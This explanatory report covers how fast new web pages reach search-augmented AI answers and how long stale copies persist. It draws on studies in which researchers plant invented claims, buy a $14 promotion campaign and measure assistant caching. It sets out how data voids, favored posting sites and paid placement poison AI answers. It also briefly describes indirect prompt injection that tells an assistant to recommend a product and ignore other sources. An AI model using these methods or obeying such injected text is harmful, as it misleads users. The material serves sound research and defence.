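# How Quickly New Web Pages Reach AI Answers, and How That Speed Can Be Exploited

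## How a new web page gets into an AI answer

A search-augmented assistant is an AI system that retrieves web pages when someone asks it a question and writes an answer from them, usually with links to its sources. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Microsoft Copilot, Perplexity and Anthropic's Claude all work this way at least some of the time. These assistants can use pages that are only hours old, and much of their usefulness comes from this, because people ask about last night's match or the software update that broke their build this morning. The same speed lets a false page reach readers before anyone has checked it. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, planted test pages and saw the first citations after anywhere from under an hour to more than five days. Several companies run the steps between publication and citation, and most of the checks in those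 steps don't test whether the page is true.

### Search and training

Assistants search the web because a language model's training data ends at a fixed date. The model has learned nothing about later events, and little about subjects that hardly anyone had written about by then. Search supplies this missing information when a user asks a question. In the developer tool that OpenAI's *Web search* describes, the model can decide from the prompt whether to search. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* that subjects missing from the training data are among those that models search for. So an assistant relies most on what it finds online when it has the least knowledge to check it against.

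A web page can also influence a model through training, but this takes months, because the developer has to collect the page, train a new model on it and release that model. Search can put a page into an answer the same day. Someone who poisons training data, by planting text for a future model to learn, therefore has to wait for that model's release. If the attempt works, the claim is stored in the model's parameters and no longer depends on any page staying online. OpenAI uses one crawler (a program that downloads web pages automatically), OAI-SearchBot, to gather pages for search and another, GPTBot, to gather them for training. A site can admit one and refuse the other. If it admits both, OpenAI may use a single crawl for both purposes, but this does not change how long either route takes.

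### Uptake delay and correction lag

Suppose someone publishes a blog post containing a false claim at nine on Monday morning, and an assistant first repeats the claim at three that afternoon. The *uptake delay*, the time from a page's publication to its first citation or use in an AI answer, is six hours. The author deletes the post at noon on Wednesday, but the assistant keeps repeating the claim until noon on Friday. The *correction lag*, the time from a page's correction or deletion to the moment AI answers stop repeating the old version, is 48 hours. Users could see the claim in the assistant's answers for 93 hours, more than half of them after the post was deleted.

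Both intervals vary by assistant and by question. One product may pick up the post on Monday while another never does, and a question that uses the post's own wording will surface it sooner than a general one. One interval can also be short while the other is long, since a system can read new pages quickly but reread old ones slowly.

### Discovery and indexing

Before an assistant can find the Monday post by searching, a search engine has to discover it. A crawler may find the post on a routine visit to the blog, or the blog can announce it through a sitemap or IndexNow. A sitemap is a file that lists a site's pages and when each last changed. According to Bing's *Keeping Content Discoverable with Sitemaps in AI Powered Search*, Bing tries to fetch a sitemap as soon as a site submits it, then usually returns at least once a day. IndexNow is faster because the site sends a notice as soon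 as it adds, changes or deletes a page. According to the slides in IETF's *IndexNow*, the engine decides separately whether to visit the page, so it can ignore a notice. Participating engines, including Bing, Yandex and Naver, share the notices with one another.

Google warns site owners that crawling can take from a few days to a few weeks, and that repeatedly requesting a crawl of the same page will not speed it up. Some pages are processed much faster. In *Confirmed*, the search consultant Aleyda Solis followed one new page that she had linked from an established site's home page. Google's console for site owners listed the page as indexed less than an hour after she submitted it, and the page appeared in Google's results a few hours later. Bing also crawled the page but did not index it at first.

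The index is the search provider's stored record of pages, from which it draws candidates for an answer. Microsoft's system stores text as embeddings, lists of numbers arranged so that passages with similar meanings lie close together. Microsoft's *Grounding at scale* reports that inserting new content and making it searchable takes a few milliseconds. The wait comes earlier, while the crawler's software determines which pages to fetch and when to revisit them, and Microsoft doesn't say how long this takes. Microsoft says the same infrastructure serves both Copilot and ChatGPT, so this applies beyond Bing. Bing's staff add that no tool can guarantee when, or how, a page will appear in AI-generated results.

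None of the operators describes a step at which anyone checks a new page's claims against the facts. The crawler reads robots.txt, but that file only sets out what a site permits crawlers to download. Microsoft has measures that can keep out junk. It mentions spam detection and "trust and quality defenses", without describing how they work, and a site that breaks Bing's rules risks reduced visibility or removal from the index, as Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Updates Bing Webmaster Guidelines (A Bit)* reports.

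Part of the delay before a correction reaches AI answers depends on the same crawling and indexing process. Sites can use IndexNow to report deleted pages as well as new ones, and a site that sends no notice has to wait for the crawler's next visit.

### Selection for a question

In the usual pipeline, as Liu and colleagues describe it, software first rewrites the user's question into search queries. A search system then returns candidate pages, a further ranking step scores them for relevance and credibility, and the language model writes from the passages that pass this step. The computation is quick, and Microsoft reports that 95% of searches on its system finish in under 165 milliseconds. But an indexed page can still wait days to appear in an answer if older pages on the same subject outrank it.

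Microsoft's *How Bing delivers search results* lists the factors Bing weighs, in rough order of importance: relevance, quality and credibility, how users behave towards a result, and freshness. Credibility includes reputation, and Microsoft gives the example of a well-known news site having a higher reputation than a brand-new blog, but freshness favors the newer page. On a crowded subject, the Monday post would probably rank below established sites. If nobody else has written about the subject, the post has no competition and its relevance is close to perfect.

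Bing's *Evolving role of the index* sets a stricter standard for AI answers. It argues that an index serving an assistant must track where a fact comes from, how old it is and whether other sources contradict it. It also counts declining to answer as a valid outcome when support is missing, stale or conflicting. These are aims, and it concedes that the field is still learning how to measure such things. The standard also leaves open the case that matters most for new pages, in which a single fresh page is the only one on its subject. That page is not stale and conflicts with nothing, so the outcome depends on whether the system counts one unknown page as support.

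Operators disclose much less about the final choice of sources than about crawling. They do not publish which sites each assistant tends to cite, so Liu and colleagues had to measure this from outside.

### Live fetch or stored copy

The search has now produced the post's address, and perhaps a snippet of its text. The assistant may next download the post as it stands at that moment, which is a live fetch, or read a copy that somebody saved earlier. The operators' defaults differ:

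- **OpenAI** allows live access by default. A developer can switch it off, and the tool then uses only cached or indexed material. OpenAI's guide gives no figure for how often it refreshes that material.
- **Google** does the reverse in the tool that lets Gemini models read a given address. According to Google's *URL context*, the tool looks in an internal index first and falls back on a live fetch if the page is not there, for instance because it is very new. Google Cloud's *URL context* warns that the index may be out of date.
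- **Anthropic** caches the pages that Claude fetches. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* cautions that the text may not match the latest version, and that the caching behavior may change over time. It states no maximum age, though each result carries the time of retrieval. Anthropic has since added a `use_cache` setting, with which a developer can bypass the stored copy.
- **Amazon** goes furthest towards stored copies: by default the search tool in AWS's *Web Search* works entirely from a snapshot of the web inside Amazon's own systems.

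Google's tool looks for a stored copy of a page before it reads the live version. A post from this morning has no stored copy, so the tool reads it live immediately. Once Google has saved a copy, the tool may miss a correction on the live page until Google replaces that copy. The same page can therefore have a short uptake delay and a long correction lag.

In Classmethod's *The story about how Claude's Web Fetch tool doesn't necessarily return the latest information* (2026), an engineer at the Japanese IT company describes what was probably a case of this. Claude kept giving the limits for a table in the messaging program Slack as 101 rows and 10,000 characters. Slack's documentation by then listed 201 rows and 20,000 characters, and ChatGPT gave those figures correctly. Claude cited the right page, and changing the model made no difference, which fits an old stored copy better than a misreading.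 The engineer could not confirm the cause and found no way to bypass the cache in the ordinary chat application. The documentation for AI web tools covers the developer versions, and the consumer products may behave differently. Measurements on web servers give a better idea of how old the stored copies are.

In one test, Solis gave Gemini and ChatGPT the address of a page before any search engine had indexed it. Gemini read the page directly and answered correctly. ChatGPT could not find it, even when Google's console first listed it as indexed. ChatGPT answered only once the page appeared in Google's results, and then it named one of the four tools on the page, in words that matched Google's snippet. The test involved one page and one tester, and because Solis supplied the address, it concerns how assistants read a page rather than how they discover it. Still, it shows that an assistant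 "searching the web" may read only a search engine's short summary of a page.

The checks at this stage protect against dangers other than false information. Google runs a content moderation check on each address and labels failures "unsafe". Anthropic lets Claude open only addresses that have appeared in the conversation, for example in a search result or a user's message, to prevent anyone from using an invented address to extract private data. A site owner who wants pages out of ChatGPT's search can block OAI-SearchBot in robots.txt, and OpenAI says its systems take about 24 hours to adjust. The block may not stop ChatGPT from visiting a page at a user's request.

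### Use in the answer

An assistant may read a page without using it in its answer. Guerra and colleagues distinguish four outcomes. A page is *cited* if both its content and a link to it appear in the answer, *used* if the content appears without the link, *listed* if the link appears without the content, and *absent* if neither does. OpenAI notes that a model often consults more pages than it cites. Counting links can therefore miss pages that shaped the answer's wording and include pages that contributed nothing.

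No editor reads the answer before the user does, so the last check is left to the user, who would have to open the cited page and judge it. A fluent answer gives them little reason to do so. On an ordinary results page, an odd mixture of blogs and fringe forums can put a reader on guard. Guerra and colleagues argue that a written answer hides this warning sign.

### What an outsider can do

The attacker in this research can take all of these steps by publishing on public sites, without privileged access to the assistant or its index. Liu and colleagues allow the attacker to open accounts, post through the normal forms and question the assistant like any other user, but not to access the model, its training data or the ranking software. Commercial operators may also use older accounts and artificial engagement, which cost money but require no privileged access. Guerra and colleagues let the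 attacker choose the page's subject, style and hosting site, but not the user's exact question.

Writing and placing web content so that AI answers cite or repeat it is called *generative engine optimization* (GEO), after search engine optimization. It can be honest. Bing's *Elevating the Role of Grounding on the AI Web* presents it as something for site owners to learn, and Microsoft supplies tools for it. A clinic might put a clear summary and its references at the top of a page, but a fraudster can do the same for a fake cure. In work that Guerra and colleagues cite, adding citations to a page in fifth place raised its presence in answers by up to 115 percent.

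A fraudster does best with a *data void*, a search term or question for which little or no reliable material exists online. Guerra and colleagues illustrate this with "Ulvexa", an invented food supplement. The seller makes up a name not found anywhere online, publishes a few pages about it, and then claims on a parents' forum that nothing else helped their child. A parent asks an assistant whether Ulvexa is safe for children. The model has no training data on the word, so it searches, and every page it finds comes from the seller. Ranking pages by reputation does little to help, because there are no better pages to place above the seller's.

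An invented name can remain a void for as long as nobody else takes an interest in it. Breaking news also opens voids, but reliable reports fill them within hours or days. A false page can exploit one of these short-lived voids only if the uptake delay is short enough for an assistant to pick the page up before the first good reporting appears.

The seller's pages are *false evidence*. They present untrue claims as ordinary information, such as a statement that doctors consider Ulvexa safe for infants, and would mislead a human reader in the same way. *Indirect prompt injection* is a different technique, in which a web page contains instructions to the AI that reads it. The page might tell the assistant, perhaps in text invisible to people, to recommend Ulvexa and ignore other sources. An assistant that obeys injected instructions may also hand over private data.

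Instructions to an AI are easier to filter out than false evidence, because they don't belong in an article about a supplement. An operator can also forbid them, as Bing did in July 2024. Search Engine Roundtable's *Prompt Injection Added To Bing Webmaster Guidelines* (2024) quotes the rule in full, under which offenders risk demotion or delisting. Search Engine Journal reports that Bing has since expanded the rule into a section on prompt injection and AI manipulation. False evidence is harder to detect because it can look like ordinary content. The sentence about doctors and infants is grammatical, relevant and polite, so a system can't reject it without knowing something about Ulvexa or the people who published the page.

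## Experiments that publish invented claims and wait for AI answers to repeat them

Uptake delay is easiest to measure with a claim that nobody has made before. A researcher publishes the claim, notes the date, and keeps asking assistants about it until one repeats it. Because the claim is invented, an answer that contains it must have drawn on the test page or a copy. Two university teams ran experiments like this in 2026. Liu and colleagues, at Fudan University in Shanghai, questioned ten assistants every day after publication, so their study gives the best evidence on timing. Guerra and colleagues, at New York University Abu Dhabi, invented more claims and compared several ways of publishing them, but waited ten days before asking about them.

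### Choosing sites that assistants already cite

The Fudan team first measured which sites the assistants cited most. In March 2026 it asked ChatGPT, Google's AI search, Grok, Perplexity and six Chinese assistants (DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi, Qwen, Wenxin and Yuanbao) 120 questions about products, news, technical matters and opinions. The answers contained 17,211 citations. Wenxin's top 20 sites accounted for 70.8% of its citations, compared with 20.5% for DeepSeek's top 20. Some of the Chinese assistants also cited their owners' sites more heavily than other assistants did. Doubao gave sites belonging to its owner, ByteDance, 13.5 times the share of citations that other assistants gave them.

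On average, ordinary users could post on about eight of an assistant's ten most-cited sites. To see how hard posting was, the team tried to open three accounts on each of 22 publishing platforms in April, and to publish up to 20 harmless posts from each account. Nineteen platforms had low or medium barriers to opening an account, typically requiring an email address or a phone number. Eighteen put posts online within minutes or with no visible wait, so any review by the platforms usually adds only minutes to the uptake delay. Publishing was sometimes harder than registering. Toutiao, a Chinese news platform, required 1,000 followers, and Reddit's communities expected new users to have earned points from other users and often deleted newcomers' posts. Counting both registration and publishing, 15 of the 22 platforms had low or medium barriers.

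### The test pages and their markers

The team wrote about three topics. The first was an invented concept, the "Cactus Gravity Protocol", which a nonexistent institute had supposedly shown to reduce cavitation (the formation of bubbles) in fuel tanks by 94.7%. The second was an opinion on an existing debate, whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years, supported by a made-up report that AI tools complete 91.3% of those programmers' tasks. The third was an invented product, a split keyboard said to reduce wrist pressure by 62.3%. The invented names and figures were unique, so the team could use them as *markers* to trace an answer's text back to the test pages.

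Before publishing, the researchers checked that nothing about the topics existed already. They asked all ten assistants about each topic and calculated what they call its prior knowledge density:

prior knowledge density = (number of assistants that gave a substantive answer) ÷ 10

An answer counted as substantive if it made at least one specific factual claim about the topic. Two researchers judged the answers independently and counted any case they could not settle as substantive. A topic passed if it scored below 0.05. With ten assistants, the lowest score above zero is 0.1, so a topic passed only if none of them gave a substantive answer. The programming question could not pass because many web articles already covered it, so the team looked for the markers instead. The team also ran ordinary web searches to confirm that the markers were new.

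The team then published 27 articles, one on each topic for each of nine platforms that the assistants favored, including Medium, YouTube, WeChat and the Chinese portal Sohu. ChatGPT drafted the articles, and the researchers edited them to a common template with subheadings, a question-and-answer section and at least three signs of authority, such as statistics or attributed quotations. Every day for a week, the team asked all ten assistants the same five questions on each topic, and collected 1,004 answers.

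The study's *citation rate* is the share of collected answers that link to at least one test page. Over the whole week it was 17.5%, or 176 answers. The *marker appearance rate* is the share whose text contains at least one marker, with or without a link. It was 7.5%, or 75 answers, over the same period. Both rates include answers collected before an assistant had found the pages and answers from assistants that never found them.

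### How long each assistant took

Eight of the ten assistants cited the invented concept within the week, four of them on the first day. The study does not list every first-citation day, but its answer counts reveal them. For each assistant, it counts answers only from the day of the first citation onward. At five questions a day, 35 answers mean that the assistant started on day 1, and 20 mean that it started on day 4. (Grok and Google have 32 and 33, which is still too many for a start on day 2.)

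| Assistant | First citation of the invented concept | Citation rate from that day on | Marker appearance rate from that day on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | Day 1 | 94% | 53% |
| Doubao | Day 1 | 86% | 66% |
| Google's AI search | Day 1 | 45% | 6% |
| Perplexity | Day 1 | 37% | 0% |
| Wenxin | Day 3 | 64% | 48% |
| Kimi | Day 4 | 65% | 50% |
| ChatGPT | Day 4 | 35% | 10% |
| Yuanbao | Day 7 | 100% | 0% |
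| DeepSeek | None in the week | – | – |
| Qwen | None in the week | – | – |

The team asked once a day, so "day 1" could mean a delay of 20 minutes or almost 24 hours. Yuanbao's perfect score is based on only five answers, all from the last day.

AI answers often cited a test page without repeating any of its claims. Perplexity linked to the test pages from the first day but never repeated a marker, while Doubao repeated a marker in about two-thirds of its answers. Perplexity's readers would therefore see the false claim only if they followed the link.

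The delay also varied by topic within the same assistant. Qwen never cited the invented concept, the Cactus Gravity Protocol, but it cited the programming and keyboard articles on day 1. Wenxin found the invented concept on day 3 and the other two topics on day 5. These differences suggest that much of the delay arises when an assistant selects sources for a particular question, after its search system has found the page.

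### Invented concepts, opinions and products

The invented concept spread furthest. Once assistants started citing the articles about it, 62.9% of their answers linked to those articles and 32.2% contained a marker. For the opinion topic, 18.8% of answers linked to the articles and 3.5% contained a marker. For the keyboard, the figures were 36.4% and 4.7%. Only three assistants cited articles on each of these two topics.

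These percentages overstate how often a user would have encountered the test pages, because they exclude every answer from before the first citation and every assistant that never cited the topic. For the invented concept, 129 answers linked to the pages, or roughly 37% of the about 350 answers that the full week of questions would have produced.

The order of the three topics fits the idea that existing pages compete with new ones. Nobody else had written about the Cactus Gravity Protocol, while an assistant answering the programming question could draw on thousands of older articles. The keyboard was also invented, but the team asked about it as a shopper would, starting with what would suit a given need, then asking for comparisons, and then asking whether to buy. Reviews of real keyboards can help answer such questions. Liu and colleagues caution that the topics also differed in other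 ways, so the experiment does not isolate competition as the cause.

The first test used only one topic of each kind, so the result for the invented concept could have been a fluke. The team repeated the test with ten more inventions, including a snack shop, a television show, a theme park and a bookstore. It published one post about each on Sohu, YouTube and the Chinese programmers' site CSDN, then asked all ten assistants three questions a day about each for a week. Nine of the ten topics reached the assistants' answers, four on day 1 and five on day 2. Of the 2,100 answers, 32.4% cited a test page and 28.8% contained a marker. DeepSeek again cited nothing. The most successful invention, a photography project, reached eight assistants. The only one that failed was an aroma storage box, apparently because the assistants misread or rewrote its name and searched for something else.

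This makes the main finding much more reliable, at least for invented subjects on well-chosen sites. The team picked Sohu, YouTube and CSDN because those sites had worked best in the first experiment, so the 32.4% is not an estimate for posts on an average site.

### Favored and unfavored sites

To measure how much the choice of site matters, the researchers wrote a pair of articles about each of five real but little-known travel destinations. The articles in each pair had the same structure, length and timing but contained different facts. For example, one described cheap local sturgeon dinners, while the other warned of petroleum pollution near the shore. The researchers put one article on a site that the assistants often cited and the other on a site they rarely or never cited. In all five pairs, the article on the often-cited site appeared in answers first.

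The team then kept adding posts on the unfavored side to see how many it would take to catch up. In the best case, the posts first showed up in AI answers after the team had published 20. In the worst case, the team published 40 posts on a self-hosted WordPress site, and no assistant cited any of them within a week.

Differences in tone may have affected the comparison. Liu and colleagues report that they balanced which site received which point of view, yet in their appendix the favored site has the more inviting description in all five pairs. But tone can hardly explain why 40 posts were not picked up at all. A week may also be too short for search engines to find and index an obscure site, so the WordPress posts might have appeared later. The result shows only that uptake there is slower than on a favored site.

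Publishing more articles on a favored site brought more citations, with diminishing returns. The team invented six pieces of equipment for a powered exoskeleton and wrote between one and 20 Sohu articles about each. A single article received 24 citations across all the assistants, and 20 articles received 128. Each invention had a different number of articles, so some of the increase may be due to the subject. ChatGPT and Qwen cited none of the articles.

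### What happened after deletion

The team kept asking about the original 27 articles for 15 days. It deleted all of them after the questions on day 11, so any citations in the last four days were to pages that no longer existed. Citations fell but did not stop. Doubao's citations of the invented concept had risen to 34 by day 10, and it still cited those articles on days 12 to 15. Several other assistants did so occasionally. Citations of the programming articles had stopped by day 12. Citations of the keyboard articles shifted from Qwen to Yuanbao and Doubao after the deletion. Yuanbao had not cited the keyboard articles in their first week, so removing a page does not reliably prevent an assistant from starting to cite it later.

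Doubao's correction lag was at least about four days, since the citations were still appearing when the experiment ended. Liu and colleagues suspect stored copies or a slow refresh of the index, but they could not tell which from outside the system. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) describes a way to separate such causes, using test pages on servers whose logs the researchers can read.

### A $14 purchase

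People can pay for this kind of exposure. Liu and colleagues found 13 companies selling GEO services, eight in the Chinese market and five in the English-language one, with advertised entry prices from $280 a year to $2,500 a month. Most offered to write content and monitor what assistants say about a client. Fewer offered to place that content on outside platforms (three according to the study's text, six according to its table). These details come from the companies' own advertising, which doesn't show whether the services work.

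So the team bought one. The researchers invented an imaging technique called PedoSAT, checked that neither the ten assistants nor three search engines had any trace of it, and approached a vendor as scientists who wanted more attention for a recent publication. They chose the cheapest option, at $14. Events then moved quickly:

- 18:16: the vendor's payment system confirmed the payment.
- By 18:44: the vendor had put 13 posts online, five of them on Sohu, four on Toutiao and the rest on three other platforms.
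- 19:44: Doubao cited one of the Sohu posts and repeated the markers in its answer.

Liu and colleagues report that the interval from posting to citation was at most one hour, counting from 18:44, when all 13 posts were up. The Sohu post could have gone online at any time after the payment, so it may have been up to 88 minutes old when Doubao cited it. Either way, this is the shortest uptake delay in the study, but it comes from one vendor, one topic and one assistant, and Doubao was among the fastest in the daily tests.

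The vendor used accounts with a history of posts about unrelated businesses, so an operator who distrusts only new accounts would have missed them. The sudden change of subject and the near-identical posts within half an hour might have exposed them, but Liu and colleagues have not tested whether such signs can flag paid campaigns without flagging ordinary marketing.

Chinese state media had staged a similar demonstration in March 2026. Journalists invented a smart wristband, the "Apollo-9", with quantum-entanglement sensors, China Daily reported. They uploaded more than a dozen promotional articles to a GEO platform called Liqing, and within hours two AI models were recommending the wristband. Three days later, according to China Media Project's *ai poisoning* (2026), several platforms were recommending it unprompted. The timing is less exact than in the Fudan purchase, but the demonstration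 suggests that the one-hour result in the Fudan case was not a fluke, and that a planted product can keep spreading after the first assistant picks it up.

### One page for each data void

The Fudan team published at least three posts about nearly every invention, while Guerra and colleagues studied the effect of a single page. They drafted 90 invented claims and kept 56, discarding any that might do harm or already had relevant material online. To check for a data void, they asked ChatGPT for everything it could find about each claim and looked for searches that returned little or nothing.

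The claims used five methods of creating or exploiting a void, which earlier researchers had described for ordinary search engines. Breaking-news claims added an invented detail to a real event, such as an explanation of why small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were all painted red. Some claims used a newly coined term ("algorithmic sanctuary zones"), and others gave an outdated term a new meaning. A fourth group gave familiar things new names, such as "dual proof login shielding" for two-factor authentication. The last group invited questions that presuppose a conspiracy, such as one in which governments use 5G towers to push people into the countryside.

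ChatGPT wrote one page of 700 to 1,000 words for each claim, in the style of a professional publication. The team varied the pages' *visibility*, meaning how easily search engines would find them and how established the site was. It put 20 pages on a domain that was more than six years old and already had links from other sites. It put another 21 on new sites hosted by GitHub and submitted these to Google by hand. The last 15 also went on new GitHub sites, but the team left search engines to find them unaided.

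The researchers then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about each claim in neutral, excited and skeptical tones, which gave 504 answers. They counted an answer as a success for the attacker if it cited, used or listed the page. Of the 504 answers, 156 (31%) met this standard, and 144 of those were full citations.

| | Old domain | New site, submitted to Google | New site, not submitted |
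|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 38% | 43% | 0% |
| Gemini | 78% | 14% | 0% |
| Sonar Pro | 52% | 30% | 0% |
| All three | 56% | 29% | 0% |

None of the 135 answers repeated the claims on pages that nobody had submitted. The two groups of new sites had the same kind of host and differed mainly in whether the team had told Google about them. The unsubmitted pages therefore failed because search engines had not found them, and an attacker can overcome this by filling in a form. Using an established domain helped a great deal with Gemini and Sonar Pro but not with ChatGPT, although small differences are hard to interpret because the claims varied between groups.

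Guerra and colleagues used logistic regression, a statistical model, to estimate how each factor changed the odds of success with the others held constant. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and an odds ratio here compares the odds in one condition with the average across all conditions of the same type. Breaking-news claims had the highest odds ratio of the five kinds, 3.57. Conspiracy questions had the lowest, 0.29, perhaps because loaded wording makes the assistants more cautious. Success still depended heavily on the individual claim. A page about green jackets at an AI summit in New Delhi succeeded in all nine of its answers, while the page about 5G towers succeeded in none.

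The breaking-news result is weak evidence about the first hours after an event, because the pages had been online for 25 days when the team collected these answers. The pages still influenced the answers because no reporter had any reason to write about the color of the aircraft at an air show, so the void remained. News coverage would soon fill a void around a disaster or an election.

Writing techniques made no measurable difference. In a preliminary study of ordinary web pages, the team had found that precise technical terms and statistics each roughly doubled the odds that ChatGPT would retrieve a page. It included these two features, plus inline citations, an opening summary and safety advice, in 46 of the 56 pages, and removed all five from the other ten. The results rule out a twofold change in the odds, but not a smaller one. The techniques probably didn't help much because GEO helps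 a page compete with other pages, and a page in a data void has no competitors.

Users had few ways to protect themselves. Answers cited or used a test page slightly less often when the question was skeptical than when it was excited, but the difference was small enough to be chance, and so were the differences between assistants. Only 40 of the 149 answers that cited or used a test page (26.8%) expressed any doubt about it, for example by noting that no official source confirmed the claim. These warnings were more common when the question was skeptical. ChatGPT gave a warning in 7 of 13 answers to skeptical questions, while Gemini did so in 1 of 18 answers to neutral questions. The headline figure of 31% includes answers that cited the page and cast doubt on it. About 22% of all answers cited or used a test page without any warning.

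### The ten-day wait

The Abu Dhabi study cannot show how quickly an assistant might have picked up these pages, because the team did not start asking questions until it had evidence that the AI companies' own crawlers had visited. That took ten days on the old domain, the only one whose traffic the team could see. Google had indexed the submitted pages and those on the old domain within 48 hours, so an assistant that draws on Google's index could have cited a page on day 2 without the team noticing.

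The published results come from a still later date, day 25. Answers varied from day to day, so the researchers repeated their questions until at least 80% of the claims had the same outcome on two consecutive runs for every assistant, then used the answers from the day they reached that point. This was sensible for comparing conditions, since it kept a passing fluctuation from deciding the result, but it gives only limits on the uptake delay. The delay was 25 days or less for a page that an assistant cited, and probably more than 25 days for the pages that nobody submitted, if an assistant would ever have found them.

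### Smaller tests by practitioners

Search consultants and marketers have also run many tests, usually with one site and no controls. A few are reported in enough detail to provide some evidence about timing.

Yesilyurt (2025), in *What Happens When You Launch a Website Without Google or Bing?*, bought a new domain, published six AI-written posts there on July 8, 2025, and announced them only through IndexNow. After three days, no search engine had indexed any of them. On July 18, three pages appeared in Google's results and one in Bing's. ChatGPT showed three as sources, with the same descriptions that Google displayed. The uptake delay was therefore between three and ten days. This fits the Fudan result for the self-hosted WordPress site and suggests that some of those 40 posts might have surfaced if the team had waited longer. Yesilyurt works for Peec AI, which has a commercial interest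 in the subject, but the test promotes no product.

Claims on an established personal site can reach AI answers much faster. In January 2026, search consultant Lily Ray published an AI-written post about a Google update that never took place, claiming that Google had approved it "between slices of leftover pizza". Ray reports in Search Engine Journal's *The AI Slop Loop* (2026) that Google's AI Overviews repeated the story within 24 hours. ChatGPT also repeated it, but noted that it did not match Google's official announcements. Ray suspected that the site's reputation in the search industry had helped, but a BBC journalist's invented hot dog ranking also took less than a day from a site with few visitors. Ray has since deleted the post because other sites had begun to spread the story, so readers can now consult only Ray's account and its screenshots.

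A page can also be indexed for weeks without reaching an answer. *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results* (Makosiewicz, 2025) describes a test for the marketing software company Ahrefs that used an invented maker of luxury paperweights, Xarumei. Google and Bing had indexed the brand's website a couple of weeks earlier, but Gemini and Google's AI Mode often could not find the company. ChatGPT used the site without trouble, and Claude never used it. Makosiewicz then planted conflicting stories about the firm on Medium, on Reddit and on a new blog. Gemini and AI Mode then repeated the Medium post's claims about a workshop in Portland and the name of its founder, even though the brand's own site carried a list of denials.

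Search Engine Journal objected that the Ahrefs test was not really about truth and lies. The objection is fair, because the official website was as fictitious as the stories that contradicted it, and many of the questions contained false premises. The test also does not report how quickly the claims reached AI answers. It still offers some support for the Fudan comparison of sites, since a post on Medium reached assistants that had overlooked the company's own website.

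### Contested subjects and real readers

Markers give these experiments unusually strong evidence that a new page caused an answer. If no assistant can say anything about PedoSAT before 18:16, and Doubao recites its specifications at 19:44 with a link to the new post, the post is the only plausible source. The precision of the timing depends on how often the assistants are questioned. A page could have reached an assistant at any time between the last failed check and the first successful one, and those checks were one day apart in the Fudan tests and seven days apart in Yesilyurt's.

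The design works best where the danger to the public is smallest. Researchers need a subject that nothing else covers, so that they can attribute an answer to a page, and one that hardly matters, so that they don't hurt anyone. Liu and colleagues excluded health, finance, elections and public safety. Guerra and colleagues included health and politics but dropped any claim that might feed an existing controversy. The programming question was the closest either study came to a contested subject, and only 3 of the 85 answers collected on it after the first citation contained a marker. A campaign on vaccines or a war would face far more competing material, but it might also have more money, older accounts and thousands of pages. Neither study shows whether the competing material or the added resources would matter more.

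The experiments don't measure the effect on readers either. The researchers wrote all the questions, and the Abu Dhabi team assumed that someone had already persuaded the user to ask about topics such as algorithmic sanctuary zones. The results don't show how many people would ever ask such questions. Both teams recorded only what the assistants wrote, so the results also don't show how many people would believe the answer, notice a warning or open the link.

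## Server measurements of how long assistants keep an old copy

The Fudan team could not tell why Doubao kept citing deleted test articles. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Yixi Chen and colleagues at KAUST, a university in Saudi Arabia, could see more of the process because they ran the web servers, whose logs record each request for a page. Between September and November 2026, they asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google about pages on those servers, mostly through the companies' APIs (the versions for developers). Google's tool kept no copies of new pages, while Anthropic's kept some for more than three days.

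### Telling a fresh fetch from a stored copy

The researchers set up two websites, one behind the delivery network Cloudflare and one that visitors reached directly. Each test page contained markers such as "TRUNC-3f9a1c0b7d2e", which the server computed from a secret key so that no model could guess them. The researchers also put a tag for each service in the page's address to show which service had sent a request, even for xAI, whose requests look like those of an ordinary browser.

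A typical test had three steps:

1. The team asked a service about a new page, and the service fetched it.
2. The team waited, and in some tests edited the page, which changed its codes.
3. The team asked for a code that the first answer had not included, then checked the log for a new request.

If the page had not changed, a correct answer without a new request meant that the service had stored the page's text, since it could not have copied the code from its own earlier answer. After an edit, a service that gave the old code without a new request was still using its stored copy, while one that requested the page and gave the new code had fetched it again. The log also showed that services sometimes requested the new version and then quoted the old one, which would not have been clear from the answers alone.

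### How long edits took to appear

| | Google | OpenAI | xAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How long the service reused a test page | No reuse seen | About 30 minutes | A day or more | A day or more; over three days for HTML pages |
| Outdated answers despite a new fetch | Not tested | About 60% | Rare (2% in one test) | None |
| Typical lag on public counters | Near zero | About 1 hour | About 8 hours | About 11 hours |

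Google's result for test pages is based on a few questions, asked 5 and 15 minutes after the first, because its tool often failed to read the team's sites. The results for the other three assistants are more reliable because the team ran each test at least three times.

OpenAI began giving updated answers about 30 minutes after the first fetch. But for about 60% of follow-up questions, it downloaded the new version and still answered from the old one. These outdated answers used about a third fewer input tokens (the units of text a model reads) than updated ones and took less time, as if the model had not read the new page. Chen and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's tool answers from the copy it already holds and uses the download to update that copy for the next person who asks. They could not inspect the tool to confirm this.

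xAI had downloaded its pages again by the time the team checked them after 32 to 33 hours. Asking about a page repeatedly did not make OpenAI or xAI keep its copy any longer, so a false page that many people ask about should expire no later than one they ignore. The team did not run this test on Anthropic because its copies lasted too long. Copies that old make it more likely that a cache explains the Classmethod engineer's case, in which Claude kept repeating outdated limits from Slack's documentation.

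### Counters that date the answer

The two test sites were new, and the services might treat established sites differently, so the team also used eight public addresses that each return a number that only rises, such as the latest item number on the forum Hacker News or the length of the Ethereum blockchain. It asked each service for the current number every 45 minutes for about three days and recorded the true values every five minutes. It then worked out how old each answer was by checking when that number had been current. For Anthropic, the team used the retrieval time that the API reports with each page, which matched the team's records to within about a minute.

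OpenAI's typical lag of an hour seems too long for a copy that lasts 30 minutes. The lag makes more sense if the assistant answers each question from the old copy and saves the new download for the next question. With questions 45 minutes apart, every answer would then use a copy at least 45 minutes old. Anthropic's 11-hour lag would fit copies that last about a day, since their average age at a random moment would be half that.

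Some answers were much older. For a counter run by the US standards agency NIST, Anthropic mostly used a copy more than ten days old. OpenAI kept giving the same number for a software registry over many rounds, until it was up to about 40 hours behind. Google was up to about 60 hours behind on two counters, but only when its fetch had failed and the model gave an old value anyway.

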